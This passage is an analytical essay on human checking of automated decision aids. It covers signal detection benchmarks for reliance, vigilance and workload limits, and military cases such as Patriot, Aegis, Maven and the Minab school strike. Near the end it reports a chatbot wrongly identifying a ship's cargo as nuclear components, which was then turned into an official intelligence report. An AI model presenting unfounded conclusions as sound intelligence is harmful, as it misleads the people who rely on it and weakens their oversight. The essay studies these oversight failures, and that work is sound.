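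Leaving part of an action to people may keep them more involved. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the release. This suggests that they were more involved, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrongly identified target.

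### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems, the Army's ground-based Patriot missile battery and the Navy's shipboard Aegis, show how much depends on things other than the degree of automation. Kahn and colleagues point out that the two have very similar modes. Crews can identify radar contacts by hand or let the system do it. They can also let the system pick out threats while a person orders the firing, or let it fire unless a person stops it.

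During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified two allied aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In at least some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had approved the attack on a misidentified contact, so the system was not firing by itself.

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was civilian and climbing.

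The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew misread correct data. Three influences help explain the difference:

- **Interface.** The Vincennes crew had the right information but did not take it in while also fighting Iranian boats. The official report on the shooting suggested adding altitude to the commander's large screen. Patriot's displays were also at fault, according to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, but there the classification itself was wrong, so making it easier to read would not have been enough.
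- **Doctrine.** Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default. It pointed out that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile, which is a good reason for automation. But crews used the same system in skies full of allied aircraft, and the review found its operating philosophy badly suited to that mission. The Navy gave people a larger role and had several sailors help identify each contact.
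- **Training.** Critics said that Patriot training relied on rote drills instead of practising judgement. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. Navy training encouraged more doubt. A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but it also told crews to assume a contact was hostile if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. The manual came out after the Vincennes incident, so it can't explain what that crew did. It does show that teaching people to doubt a machine is of limited use without a safe rule for what to do next.

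We can't say how much each influence contributed, because the incidents also differed in workload, threat and the aircraft involved. The Vincennes crew knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. To separate the influences, researchers would need to give crews the same radar tracks and change only one of the display, the default mode or the training.

Even so, the Patriot cases show that a person can nominally make the decision but in practice just pass on the machine's choice. A rule that a person must approve each attack, also a common safeguard for AI-supported targeting, is therefore weak evidence that the person checks that choice carefully.

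### The cost of withholding recommendations

Hiding the advice of an aid that is usually right also does harm, because people don't always do the work well themselves. In Layton's second case, four of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south around the storm. Their routes took about eight minutes longer than the northern one and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. In the third case, one pilot planned a detour that used 24% more fuel than the better western route.

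We can use Layton's figures to see what an airline might gain and lose. Suppose the tool suggests a good route on 980 of 1,000 flights and a poor one on the other 20, and that pilots behave as they did in the second and third cases.

| | Sketching only | Automatic suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient routes on the 980 flights | 588 | 980 | 392 more |
| Poor routes on the 20 flights | 2 | 8 | 6 more |

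At eight minutes each, the 392 better routes save about 52 hours of flying, but six more flights head for a gap between thunderstorms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the crew or air traffic control is to notice the danger and change the route again. The result is only a rough guide because the split between good and poor suggestions is invented and the groups were small. Still, it shows why neither the aid's accuracy nor the number of pilots it misleads is enough on its own to decide whether the aid should recommend routes.

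Recommendations are most useful when the operator has no time to work out the answer. A pilot seconds away from a collision needs to know whether to climb or descend, and it would be dangerous to make the pilot work this out from a traffic display. If the machine is reliable enough and the person can add nothing in the time available, the designer might automate the response fully. When there is time and a wrong action would be hard to undo, the operator should at least be able to check the diagnosis before seeing a recommendation.

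An aid can also recommend several options instead of one. Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer find the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots avoid a long search but still have to compare the options. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. The aid would also need to account for uncertainty in the forecast, or every route it offered could share the same flaw.

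## Calculating how well a person and an aid can do together

We can compare Layton's pilots with each other, but not with a pilot who made the best possible use of the tool. Signal detection theory provides that benchmark: an ideal user who combines their own evidence with the aid's output as well as anyone could. This ideal user accepts most of the aid's mistakes, which changes how we interpret some of the earlier results.

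### Two criteria instead of one

In 1985, D. E. Robinson and Robert Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, in which a person with an aid switches between two criteria depending on the aid's output. For example, an analyst looking for launchers in satellite images should accept weaker evidence before reporting one if the aid flags the image, and demand stronger evidence if it doesn't.

We can find the best size for this shift by measuring the strength of the analyst's own evidence, x, from the midpoint between the two bell curves. The curve for images with a launcher then peaks at d′/2, and the curve for images without one peaks at −d′/2. The height of the first curve at x divided by the height of the second is e^(d′x), which is how strongly the evidence favours a launcher.

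Suppose that half the images contain a launcher, that both kinds of error are equally harmful, and that the aid is right with probability p whether or not there is a launcher. After the aid flags an image, the odds of a launcher are p/(1 − p) to one. Suppose also that the aid's errors are independent of the analyst's, so the aid is no more likely to fail on images the analyst finds hard. We can then multiply the two:

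odds of a launcher = [p / (1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

The analyst should report a launcher when these odds are better than even. Taking logarithms, this happens when:

x > −ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

If the aid does not flag the image, the minus sign disappears. The best shift is therefore the log odds that the aid is right, divided by the analyst's d′. It grows as the aid becomes more accurate and shrinks as the analyst's d′ increases.

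### A worked example

An analyst with a d′ of 1.5 is right 77% of the time alone. If the aid is right 93% of the time, the log odds that it is correct are ln(0.93/0.07) = 2.59, so the best shift is 2.59/1.5 = 1.72 standard deviations in either direction. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology paper, gives the formulas for the results.

| | Ignores the aid | Shifts half as far as ideal | Ideal shift | Shifts twice as far as ideal | Copies the aid |
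|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 3.45 | – |
| Agrees with the aid when it is right | 77.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Agrees with the aid when it is wrong | 22.7% | 54.5% | 83.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Correct overall | 77.3% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The ideal analyst beats the aid by only half a percentage point. An analyst who shifts half as far does much better than they would alone but worse than the aid. Beating the aid takes a shift of at least seven-tenths of the ideal distance. Shifting too far does little harm here, because at worst the analyst ends up copying a good aid.

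If only one image in ten contains a launcher and a miss is still as harmful as a false alarm, both criteria move up by 1.46 standard deviations. The ideal analyst then goes along with only 31% of the aid's false alarms but 99% of its misses, and so commits an omission error nearly every time the aid misses a launcher. If a miss were nine times as harmful as a false alarm, this would again cancel the effect of the base rate, and the figures in the table would apply.

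### Following wrong advice can be the right policy

The ideal analyst accepts 83.5% of the aid's errors because they can see only that the aid's output conflicts with their own impression, not whether the aid is wrong. In this example, when the analyst's unaided answer would differ from the aid's, the aid is right four times out of five, so the analyst should overrule it only when their own evidence is unusually strong.

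The ideal analyst is right in 65% of the cases where they overrule the aid. The half-shifter overrules it more often but is right in only 39% of those cases.

Researchers often score reliance without this benchmark. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the ideal analyst over-relies on the aid in five out of six cases where it fails. The ideal analyst would also score badly on a stricter count, which includes only right answers that a person changes to wrong ones. If they gave a first answer before seeing the aid's output, they would abandon 79% of their right answers when the aid was wrong.

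Following wrong advice is therefore not enough to prove automation bias. To call the errors in Dratsch's experiment bias, for instance, we would also need to know how well the radiologists read without the system and what accuracy they had reason to expect from it.

The benchmark doesn't justify accepting every error, though. Suppose the aid is right on 99% of clear images and 75% of images with snow, and a quarter of the images have snow. The aid is still right 93% of the time overall. An analyst who knows about the snow should shift much less toward the aid's answer on those images. They would then accept only 49% of the aid's errors in snow, and their overall accuracy would rise from 93.5% to 94.9%.

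An analyst can therefore lose accuracy by relying on the aid too much or too little overall, or by failing to notice when it is less trustworthy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring these losses separately by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. A designer who tells people to trust the aid more, or to trust it less, addresses only the first loss.

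### How much a pair can gain

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best joint performance for many combinations of person and aid. They found that a simple formula comes close to the results:

best joint d′ ≈ √(d′person² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′person × d′aid)

In the example, the aid's d′ is 2.95 and the formula gives 3.10, slightly more than the 3.03 from the full calculation. If the aid showed the exact strength of its evidence instead of a yes or no, the last term would disappear and the best joint d′ would be 3.31, which corresponds to about 95% correct.

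A person and an aid gain most from working together when they are about equally good. When both have a d′ of 1, their best joint d′ is about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, the pair reaches about 1.08, barely better than the person alone. If the aid's d′ is 2, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

These are upper limits. They assume that decisions are yes or no and that one event doesn't affect the next. The bell curves are assumed to have equal spreads and to keep their shape when an alert appears. The person's information is assumed to be uncorrelated with the aid's once we know whether a target is present. Finally, the aid's threshold is assumed to be the one that gives the pair its best performance. Sorkin and Woods (1985) had already shown in *Systems with Human Monitors* that this is not the threshold at which the aid performs best on its own.

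Meyer and Kuchar also assume that the operator and the organisation have the same goals, and that an error has the same consequences for the operator whatever the aid's output. The radiologists in Kim's study who felt legally obliged to follow up doubtful marks would not fit this assumption.

The size of the shift matters most when the person and the aid differ in accuracy. Giving a weak aid too much weight can make a person less accurate than they would be alone, and giving a strong aid too little can leave them less accurate than the aid. The half-shifter's move of 0.86 standard deviations is too small for an aid that is right 93% of the time. For an aid that is right 60% of the time, the same move is more than three times as large as it should be, and the analyst would be right on 75% of images, compared with 77% alone.

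The same habit can therefore lead people to under-use one aid and over-use another. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people gave valid aids too little weight and useless ones too much. People adjust their criterion too little even without an aid, so the problem may have little to do with trust in machines.

### How people compare with the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested whether people come close to this limit. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The colours were split 52 to 48 on average, so the task was hard. On some trials, an aid gave its answer first. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after each trial participants learned whether they had been correct.

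People were right on about 84% of trials when working alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have been right more often if they had always copied the aid's answer.

The researchers then calculated how well each person would have done under seven rules for combining the two judgements. A positive number in the table means the rule would have given a higher d′ than people actually achieved.

| Rule | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
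|---|---|
| Average both strengths of evidence, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
| Average both strengths of evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Use the ideal contingent criteria | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either judge does | +0.46 |
| Let the better judge decide every case | +0.29 |
| Use the aid's answer on 93% of trials and one's own on the rest | +0.11 |
| Settle every disagreement with a coin flip | −0.27 |

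Only the coin flip would have done clearly worse than the participants. The first two rules need an aid that shows how strong its evidence is. In two of the experiments the aid showed this as a number, but the number made no measurable difference, even when people earned points for correct answers. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), tested five formats for the aid's judgement, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people used the aid inefficiently with all of them.

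The overall scores came closest to those of someone who uses the aid's answer on 93% of trials, but people were probably not following that rule. Someone following it would have leaned much further towards the aid's answer. Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to the data and found that people had shifted their criterion by 0.54 to 0.60 standard deviations, about half the ideal of 1.19. The half-shifter in the worked example is therefore fairly realistic.

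Another model fitted the data equally well. It assumes that when people disagree with the aid, they defer to it with a fixed probability, however sure they are of their own answer. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the explanation that people shift too little, because the deference model worked only if participants were spread evenly between never deferring and always deferring.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, ran two experiments in which people classified numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best explanation was that people shifted their criterion too little on some trials and deferred to the aid on others. If this is right, the same person can give the aid too little weight on one case and ignore their own evidence on the next, and averaging across cases would hide both mistakes.

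### Better aids, less efficient use

In a later experiment, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People came close to ideal performance with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid. The ideal strategy with the 60% aid is to almost ignore it, so people's reluctance to follow advice did little harm, even though they were no better at using that aid than the others.

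Under the shift formula, the more accurate the aid, the further a person should shift their criterion. For someone with a d′ of 1.5, the best shift is 0.27 standard deviations when the aid is right 60% of the time, 1.16 at 85% and 2.12 at 96%. Halving the person's d′ doubles each of these shifts. We should therefore expect the largest shortfall when a very good aid helps with a very hard task, and *Leaving money on the table* (2026) reports this result from an experiment with 127 people.

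People will probably do better with an upgraded aid, but by less than you would expect from its accuracy.

More realistic tasks don't seem to help. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) describes three experiments in which people looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They did about as well as if they had settled disagreements with the aid by flipping a coin, which is worse than in the dot experiments. It made little difference whether the aid's answer came before or after the image, or how common knives were. McCarley (2020) found that people worked less efficiently with an aid than with another person.

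### Under-use and harmful errors together

The worked example shows how these findings can be reconciled with the studies of automation bias, in which people accepted far too many of the aid's mistakes. The half-shifter gives the aid too little weight on average. Over 1,000 images, they still avoid about 161 errors they would have made alone, but the aid also leads them to change about 22 right answers to wrong ones.

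The ideal analyst avoids about 205 errors and makes about 43 new ones. An investigator who looked only at errors caused by the aid would conclude that the ideal analyst was the more biased of the two. But if one of those 43 errors leads to a strike on a civilian truck, the policy's being right on average does not make up for the harm. A way to recognise such cases, or a different weighting of the two kinds of error, would help.

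Real decisions show the same mixture. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and criminal rearrest. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

If we count accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, the pooled figures give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. People were therefore poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept either. Their final answers were right in about 52% of the disagreements, whereas always adopting the AI's answer would have made them right in about 62%.

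How people could have improved differed by task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have done much better just by accepting the AI's advice more often. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People already accepted advice about as often as they should have on this task, and could have improved only by choosing better when to accept it.

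In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with the AI's right one. The AI misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had initially got right. These percentages have different denominators, so we can't tell from them which mistake was more common overall.

### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

All the gains calculated so far assume that the person and the aid make independent errors, which is optimistic. A radiologist and an AI system look at the same mammogram, and a cancer hidden by dense tissue is hard for both to detect.

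In the worked example, we can let the strength of the analyst's evidence and the strength of the aid's evidence be correlated among images of the same kind. A correlation of 0 is the independent case.

| Correlation | Best possible accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 94.8% |
| 0 | 93.5% |
| 0.3 | 93.0% |

Even a modest positive correlation removes nearly all of the benefit of adding the analyst, because the analyst is more likely to be wrong on the same images as the aid and so less likely to catch its errors. An analyst who kept using the shift for independent errors would be right 92.9% of the time, slightly less often than the aid.

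A negative correlation means that the person and the aid each tend to do well where the other does badly. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision-maker can then find strategies that guarantee an improvement, even without knowing exactly how good each one is. This is a reason for designers to choose an aid that uses information the operator lacks, even if another aid is a little more accurate by itself.

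People can also give too much weight to an AI's agreement with them. If a doctor and an AI system both rely on the same blood test, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a user who overlooks this and counts the shared evidence twice, as experiments suggest some radiologists do. When the overlap is small, the AI still helps. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the user's decisions worse, and only a much stronger one improves them. When nearly all the information is shared, the best choice is always to have either the person or the AI decide alone.

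The question-answering teams may have made a similar mistake. Each team had two AI systems. When one of them agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5% of its chances to switch to the right answer.

### Effort, learning and search

The ideal analyst always examines the image, at no cost. For a real one, checking takes time and energy. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone, and who should accept when:

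AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − (cost of effort / stakes)

The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort of working out an answer is as bad for someone as losing a tenth of the stakes, and they are right 77% of the time, they should accept answers from an AI they know is right only 67% of the time. Their employer may still want them to check, because it bears the consequences of the errors but not the effort. An aid that adds nothing to accuracy could also be worth having if it makes the work easier.

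The ideal analyst also knows both d′ values from the start. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew the aid's accuracy and got feedback on every trial, but still shifted too little. Most operators have to work out how good the aid is from a few cases with known outcomes, and may have to start again after a software update. Their own skill can change too, as it did for the students who got out of practice at controlling the simulated oxygen supply.

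The model's most serious omission is how people search. It treats the person's evidence as fixed, but a cue changes where people look and for how long. If the analyst in the example relaxed and their d′ fell from 1.5 to 1.0, even an ideal shift would give only 93.0%, and the pair would lose its small advantage over the aid. But Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment in which people may have examined the evidence more carefully after an alert.

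This makes real failures hard to interpret. When Taib's readers overlooked cancers that the software had not marked, they may have looked as carefully as usual but demanded more evidence, as they should according to the model. Or they may have searched less, and no choice of criterion can make up for that. To tell which happened, researchers would need to check whether readers looked at each missed cancer and ask them how suspicious the spot seemed.

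## How time, workload and scale limit human checking

Unlike the ideal analyst in the previous section, real operators have other images waiting, can look at only one at a time, and become less effective as they tire over a shift. Designers can treat operators' time and attention as limited resources and work out in advance whether they will have enough of both to do the checking an aid requires.

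### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrol could keep watch before they began to miss things. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). He used a clock-like device with a pointer that moved around a blank dial one small step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. People missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each of the next three.

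Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth largely prevented it by letting people rest every other half-hour, or by telling them after each signal whether they had caught it. People who monitor a reliable aid rarely get that kind of feedback.

Later researchers disagreed about what declines. People may adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as they learn how rare signals are, they may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or their attention may lapse briefly. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that d′, which measures how well people tell signals from non-signals, fell mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found signs of all three changes in a single task. The cause matters for design because a rest may restore attention but won't necessarily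 correct a criterion that has become too strict.

The laboratory results don't carry over to every job. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) studied the screening mammograms of about 1.2 million women in England and found no decline in cancer detection as readers worked through a batch. Those readers set their own pace and could look at an image for as long as they liked, whereas Mackworth's signals vanished within a second. We should therefore expect detection to decline more for someone watching live video than for someone working through a stack of images.

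Having almost nothing to do is also a problem. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013) describes a four-hour simulation in which the system needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. People were distracted almost half the time. But some distraction is harmless if people return to the task often enough. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session, but regularly switched back and scored within 1% of the best.

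### When two tasks need the same eyes

Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several partly separate pools of attention. Under this theory, called multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they use the same sense, the same kind of material (spatial or verbal) or the same stage of processing. An analyst watching drone video can listen to a colleague more easily than read the colleague's typed messages, because reading takes the analyst's eyes off the video.

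Spoken alerts are easier for the operator to notice, but they don't help much with checking. If the alert is about a launcher near the road, the operator still has to look at the road, and both the alert and the video require a decision. A sound can also interrupt something more important. Designers have to allow time for checking because it usually needs the operator's vision and the same kind of judgement as the main task.

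### How much checking fits into an hour

Suppose an aid makes 40 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes 75 seconds. Checking them all takes 50 minutes, or 83% of the operator's time. At 60 recommendations an hour, the checks would take 75 minutes, so the operator could not properly check every one.

The trouble starts before the hour is full, because recommendations don't arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly t seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

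average wait = (u × t) / [2 × (1 − u)]

Here u is utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy. The wait grows slowly at first, then very quickly as u approaches 1.

| Recommendations an hour | Time needed for checks | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 min | 50% | 38 s |
| 34 | 42.5 min | 71% | 1.5 min |
| 40 | 50 min | 83% | 3.1 min |
| 46 | 57.5 min | 96% | 14 min |
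| 60 | 75 min | 125% | keeps growing |

An operator who receives 60 cases an hour can check 48 properly and let 12 through unchecked, or spend a minute on each without a break. They could also put off the extra cases, but the backlog would grow by 12 every hour. Most operators would probably choose to check less, especially if the aid is usually right. Their employer may not notice, because the number of approvals stays the same.

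In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) looked for the point at which operators' performance begins to suffer. Forty-two US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they performed clearly worse on three measures and knew less about the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested 70% utilisation as a threshold for predicting a serious decline in performance.

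By that standard, the operator with 40 recommendations an hour has too many, and the limit would be about 34. The threshold is a rule of thumb from a simulation and may differ for work such as reading scans. A threshold well below 100% makes sense because people also need time to watch the overall situation and plan ahead, which is mostly not counted as "busy" time in such studies.

### How many systems one person can supervise

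Researchers in robotics asked a related question about machines that run mostly on their own. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed an estimate called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If a drone can search for 10 minutes before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes 2 minutes, the operator has time for five other drones while it flies alone. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 10/2 + 1 = 6.

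With six drones, though, the operator is busy all the time, because each drone needs 2 minutes of attention in every 12. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and the same operator could supervise only four drones while staying below 70% utilisation.

Even this assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time that drones spend waiting:

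fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes, the estimated number of drones one operator can handle (the fan-out) drops from 6 to 3.5. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators were slow to realise that a drone needed them. Even with a highly automated system that left people only the exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. More automation lengthens neglect time, which raises the calculated fan-out, but it can leave the operator less aware of what each machine is doing.

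### Cognitive surrender and the 30-second limit

These calculations assume that people use the time they have for checking. Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the Wharton School to test what people do, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

Participants answered seven puzzles that each suggest an obvious but wrong answer. A well-known puzzle of this type is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but many people think of 100. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

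In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. After asking, they followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers, at 77% compared with 65%.

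The 79.8% figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have thought of the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles where people didn't consult the chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference to those, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people did consult it.

Trusting the chatbot was not necessarily foolish, either. An ordinary chatbot would get most such puzzles right, and by the benchmark in the previous section, a person who expects good advice should accept some bad advice too. But these answers were easy to check, because anyone who worked out how long one machine takes to make one widget would see the mistake.

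The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Solved with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate, partly because unanswered puzzles counted as wrong, but it did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice. People with unlimited time still followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers, so lack of time can't have been the main reason they failed to catch them. Hurried operators may need more time to check advice properly, but this result suggests that more time alone won't be enough.

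In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been correct. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often, at 92.2% compared with 87.6%. If we again count accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, their d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was 1.22, compared with 0.31. General suspicion can't explain this improvement, because it would have made them follow right advice less often.

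Still, participants followed well over half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which one helped. Few operators could get feedback so quickly.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software combines more than 150 sources of data and supports work from choosing targets to directing operations. By September, more than 100,000 US personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

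The pace works out at about 42 targets an hour on the first day and about 400 a day after that. These averages don't show how long anyone had to check a target, because many people shared the work and planners had prepared the first day's list beforehand. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) offers better evidence. In it, people involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry say staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

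### The school in Minab

The first day's target list included a building in the southern town of Minab that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. But according to Just Security, a website on law and security, satellite images show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. It had become a school, with bright walls and playgrounds. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit it, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by the Los Angeles Times' count. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

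American responsibility is well supported, although the US government had not publicly accepted it by late September. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an ongoing military investigation had found the US responsible. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two early damage reviews had also indicated US responsibility within a week. The evidence that the data was out of date is also strong, because anyone can see the changes to the site in commercial satellite images.

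One analyst had noticed them as early as 2019. According to a Bloomberg report cited by the Los Angeles Times, the analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The analyst had done the check properly, but the result never reached the people who needed it.

United Nations investigators concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

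Claims about what went wrong among the staff are less certain, because they come from unnamed officials and the Pentagon has not released its findings. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming first strike had left too little time to finalise targets. They also said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

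The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats a more serious allegation, which CNN attributed to three sources, that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If that is true, the failure resulted partly from a decision by people who knew the risk, and a better display would not have prevented it.

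heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that the chatbot blamed in some early accounts apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Former officials quoted by Military Times blamed people for feeding Maven stale data. They are probably right about where the error began, but that doesn't explain why nobody caught it. The software may have worked as designed, but if staff took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the target data was sound, they made an omission error.

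Fewer people were also available to do the checking. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to both the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning. They don't know whether reviewers would have raised the alarm.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that this had already caught some anomalies. It could be a real improvement, because software can compare every target with recent images and old notes without getting tired. But it also gives staff a better reason to accept a target when Maven raises no warning, so they need to know which records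 it compares and which it can't access.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A second case from the same war concerns a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe the case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story that relies on four unnamed sources.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells how an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. Drawing on public information and secret intercepts, the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when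 officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake.

The rewriting probably made the error harder to catch, because a report in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the evidence, while a chatbot's answer invites at least some doubt. Officials apparently learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo only when they looked more closely. Each later reader also had reason to assume that someone earlier had checked the manifest. More readers add little protection unless at least one of them checks the source.

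The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one CNN source's judgement about something that did not happen. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, which supplied the original intelligence, responded to CNN's questions. We also don't know whether a routine safeguard prompted the closer look or somebody happened to be suspicious.

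Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that some intelligence officials say AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to work faster. Several sources told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These are impressions, but they fit the workload calculation. If a tool halves the time needed to write a report and managers respond by asking for twice as many, analysts gain no time for checking.

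### The case for speed

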